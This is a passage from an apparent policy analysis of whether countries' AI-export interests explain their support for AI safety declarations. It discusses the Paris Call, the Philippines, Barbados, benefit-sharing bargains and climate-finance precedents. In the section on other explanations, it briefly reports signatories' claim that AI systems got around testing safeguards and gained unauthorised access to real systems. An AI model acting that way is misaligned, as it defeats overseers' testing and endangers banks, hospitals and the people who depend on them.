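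The United States and China are missing from the September list and from both early Paris lists. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed in Paris, but Google and Meta did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the text as too weak. It has no deadlines and no limit on model capabilities, and developers need to support independent testing only "where appropriate".

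The two lists allow a crude test of the trade predictions on the twelve economies classified earlier as net sellers or buyers.

| Group | September list | Dutch list for the Paris Call | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net sellers with high adoption | – | United Kingdom | India, Israel, Luxembourg, United States |
| Net sellers with low adoption | – | – | Philippines, Costa Rica, Sri Lanka |
| Net buyers | Germany, Ireland | Japan | Saudi Arabia |

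Three of the four buyers signed something, and only one of the eight sellers did. If the four signers were chosen at random, at least three would be buyers about one time in fifteen. But Ireland only just counts as a buyer, and a year earlier it would have been a seller. If Ireland is counted as a seller, the resulting split, or a more uneven one, would happen by chance almost one time in four.

The pattern is also the opposite of what trade interests would predict. Buyers gain from cheap services, so they should oppose limits that keep prices up, while sellers with low AI adoption should welcome those limits. The effect on prices may be too small for either side to care about, since testing before release, the main demand in both texts, would barely change the price of a set of accounts. Both texts also stayed open for signature, and the leaders who joined the Paris Call later might change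 the count.

The result for AI suppliers fits the evidence better. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi text, but they gave up nothing by doing so, and neither is on the safety lists. In September President Trump had leading AI executives sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The American government has also restricted models, as it did in June, but on its own authority. The table predicts this behavior from a supplier that wants to keep control of access, although a government worried about cyberattacks might do the same.

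### The Philippines and Barbados

The Philippines has the strongest trade interest in an AI slowdown, yet its government has been promoting adoption. In November 2026 President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. signed an executive order that adopts a national framework for AI governance and creates a council to oversee policy, infrastructure and the workforce (Newsbytes.PH, *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy*, 2026). The same month, Finance Secretary Frederick Go called for responsible AI adoption to support jobs and business growth (Silvestre, *Asean signs digital economy pact as PH pushes responsible AI adoption*, 2026). South-East Asian ministers had just signed an agreement in Manila to make cross-border online trade easier, which should help Filipino exporters and their regional competitors.

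At the UN, the Philippines treated AI as a military matter. In the Philippine Mission's *Arria-Formula Meeting on "Harnessing Safe, Inclusive, Trustworthy AI"* (2025), its delegate spoke about international peace and security and recalled that the country had co-sponsored a General Assembly resolution on military AI. The Philippines has good reason to care about military AI because of its dispute with China over the South China Sea, regardless of how AI affects its call centres.

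These statements are consistent with a losing exporter seeking faster access to AI. They are also consistent with a government that doesn't expect to lose, or one that would like a slowdown but sees no chance of getting it.

Barbados co-hosted a summit on AI safety with the UN on 23 November, although it depends largely on tourism and so, by the trade argument, its government should have little direct interest in safety limits. Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also said that a condition of sale should be a "kill switch" that lets her government cut off a supplier's models in an emergency.

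Mottley's demands reflect Barbados's position as a customer that buys its AI from companies it can't regulate, and where a failure at one or two banks could disrupt the whole island's economy. Her kill switch would let the buyer's government end the service, whereas in June the seller's government ended it for Anthropic's customers. She also wanted access. At the summit she said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Barbados's income depends far more on whether office workers in rich countries can still afford a holiday there, but an AI treaty is unlikely to settle that.

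### Do people with exposed jobs want stricter rules?

Governments also respond to voters, so exposure to AI might affect policy through public opinion. In three survey experiments, Baobao Zhang (2019, *No Rage Against the Machines*) told American workers about automation's current and likely future effects on jobs. This convinced them that automation threatened American jobs but didn't change their views on welfare, trade or immigration.

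Zhang's experiments predate ChatGPT and didn't cover AI regulation, but they suggest that people can believe a technology threatens jobs without changing what they want from the government. If that is also true in Manila, a slow loss of contact-centre work might not push Philippine politicians towards any particular position on AI.

The declarations and speeches don't show whether exposure is linked to support for regulation. A fair test would be to ask people in many countries about specific rules, such as compulsory testing or a tax on AI services, and compare the answers of those who sell exposed services abroad with those of people in similar jobs at home. Questions about "regulating AI" in general wouldn't help much, because someone who fears losing a job and someone who fears a cyberattack would both say yes.

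### Benefit sharing as a bargain

Benefit sharing could give countries a reason to accept safety rules that they would otherwise ignore. An AI company can run its models wherever there are enough chips, so a rule is more useful to everyone if all countries accept it.

Suppose a rule would lower the chance of a disaster, and AI-supplying countries would together gain $50 billion a year if every country followed it. Twenty poorer countries would each lose $1 billion a year by joining, because they would turn away data centres or get new models later. Without compensation, they stay out. If the suppliers pay each of them $1.5 billion a year, or $30 billion in total, the suppliers still gain $20 billion a year and each of the twenty gains $0.5 billion.

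India and China stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, until richer countries agreed in 1990 to pay poorer ones' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The treaty also gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade in the old chemicals with countries outside it.

Several proposals would share the benefits of AI. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, a Geneva research organisation run by developing countries, asked for a governance framework that makes benefit sharing easier. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. Participants at the Barbados summit wanted governments, companies and philanthropists to set up regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI.

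A shared GPU pool could help a firm like the one in Cebu. An open-weight model cost $12 per contract there, including $8 for rented computing, which was too much for AI to raise value added in services for local clients. If a pool cut the computing cost to $3, the total would fall to $7, which is about the highest cost at which AI would still raise value added, based on Brazil's figures. Firms that never used the pool would also gain, because a commercial supplier could no longer charge them more than $7.

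Guterres wants to combine this kind of help with safety rules. On 23 November he asked member states to start work on a global framework for managing AI risks and to develop it within a year. He said it would include common safety measures and testing, independent oversight of advanced models, and support to help every country apply the rules. The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies must be accountable the way makers of aircraft and medicines are, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to finish the talks.

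### Why losing exporters might get little

The proposals don't yet specify who would pay, how much or for how long. Even the Group of 77 asked only for voluntary financing, perhaps because it expected rich countries to refuse anything else. Climate finance is a discouraging precedent. In 2009 rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year by 2020. By the OECD's count, they first reached that sum in 2022, and much of it was loans.

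Training and GPU pools also differ from compensation. The Philippines could lose $4 billion a year in contact-centre income, equal to around 6% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. A regional computing centre would replace little of that income. It might help young Filipinos start software companies, but those companies wouldn't necessarily hire a 45-year-old who has spent a career in contact centres.

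Either side could break the bargain. A supplier country could stop paying after an election. A recipient could take the money and still let a company train a forbidden model, which inspectors might have trouble detecting. The institution that the September signatories want to explore would help with forbidden training but not with missed payments. The Philippines could respond to missed payments by leaving the agreement, but leaving would hurt a supplier country only if the Philippines had something that AI companies needed.

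The countries with the most to lose also have little to bargain with. American and Chinese companies will build the most advanced models whether or not the Philippines signs an agreement. Suppose only three of the twenty countries in the example have enough cheap electricity and money to host a large AI company. The suppliers can then pay those three $4.5 billion in total and the other seventeen nothing. The three might well be Gulf states, which already have the money and, as buyers of knowledge services, mostly gain when the price falls. A safety agreement pays the countries that could undermine safety, and those are not usually the ones that lose income.

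India has more bargaining power than the Philippines because it has a huge number of potential customers for AI companies and sells far more software. But it also adopts AI faster, so it may prefer to use that power to get better access for its own firms.

Large buyers have power too. Macron told the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they could sell in a market. That would work like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. AI companies would find it hard to give up the European market, but if Barbados tried this alone, a company could leave. Small countries would do better as a group, provided that none of them made a separate deal.

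Small countries may be able to offer AI suppliers local experts who can test models in their languages, which suppliers can't easily get elsewhere. A brief from the UN's scientific panel reports that AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. Companies need the test results because anyone with a translation app can get around a safeguard that fails in one language. But suppliers would buy this testing like any other service, and would pay nowhere near $4 billion a year for it.

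### Other explanations for countries' positions

Security concerns explain the safety texts better than trade interests do. The September signatories wrote that AI systems had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Such access threatens banks and hospitals whether a country exports software or tourism, which would explain why Kenya, Singapore, Ireland and the United Arab Emirates could all sign. Concern about AI has also spread quickly among leaders. At the UN General Assembly, 135 of them raised it in 2026, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

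Alliances partly explain who signed, since governments that already work together find it easier to agree on a text. Eleven of the 20 countries on the September list belong to NATO, as do six of the nine on the Dutch list. But the United States signed neither, so its NATO allies weren't simply following its lead.

The Philippines has closer ties to American technology policy. Marcos has questioned protests against Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure supplies of chips and other inputs for AI (Silvestre, 2026, *Marcos Jr. questions Pax Silica protests as lawmaker calls for skills training*). Rolando Valeriano, a lawmaker, wants engineering courses to prepare Filipinos for jobs in those industries. A government that hopes to attract chip factories through the partnership has a reason to avoid rules that Washington dislikes. It may also see the factories as a replacement for call-centre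 work, which would make its trade interest hard to separate from the alliance.

Industrial policy could also matter. Four of the nine governments on the Dutch list have a home company among the Paris signatories: Cohere (Canada), Mistral (France), Synthesia (Britain) and Sakana AI (Japan). None of these companies builds models as capable as those of the American leaders, so limits on the most advanced models would do them little harm and might give them time to catch up.

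Few leaders would say publicly that they want slower AI to protect export earnings, so their speeches are weak evidence of whether they want it.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres met South-East Asian leaders and urged them to close the digital divide, according to Silvestre (2026), *UN chief urges Asean to widen access to AI benefits*. He also said that developing countries should have more say in the rules for new technologies.

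Changes over time would be better evidence. If trade interests drive policy, governments should start asking for compensation or a slower pace after their export earnings fall. Countries with the same alliances and security worries but steady earnings should not. Sri Lanka, whose IT and outsourcing earnings fell by more than a tenth in 2026, is an obvious first case to examine. The Philippines would be a stronger case if its contact centres began to lay off staff in large numbers.
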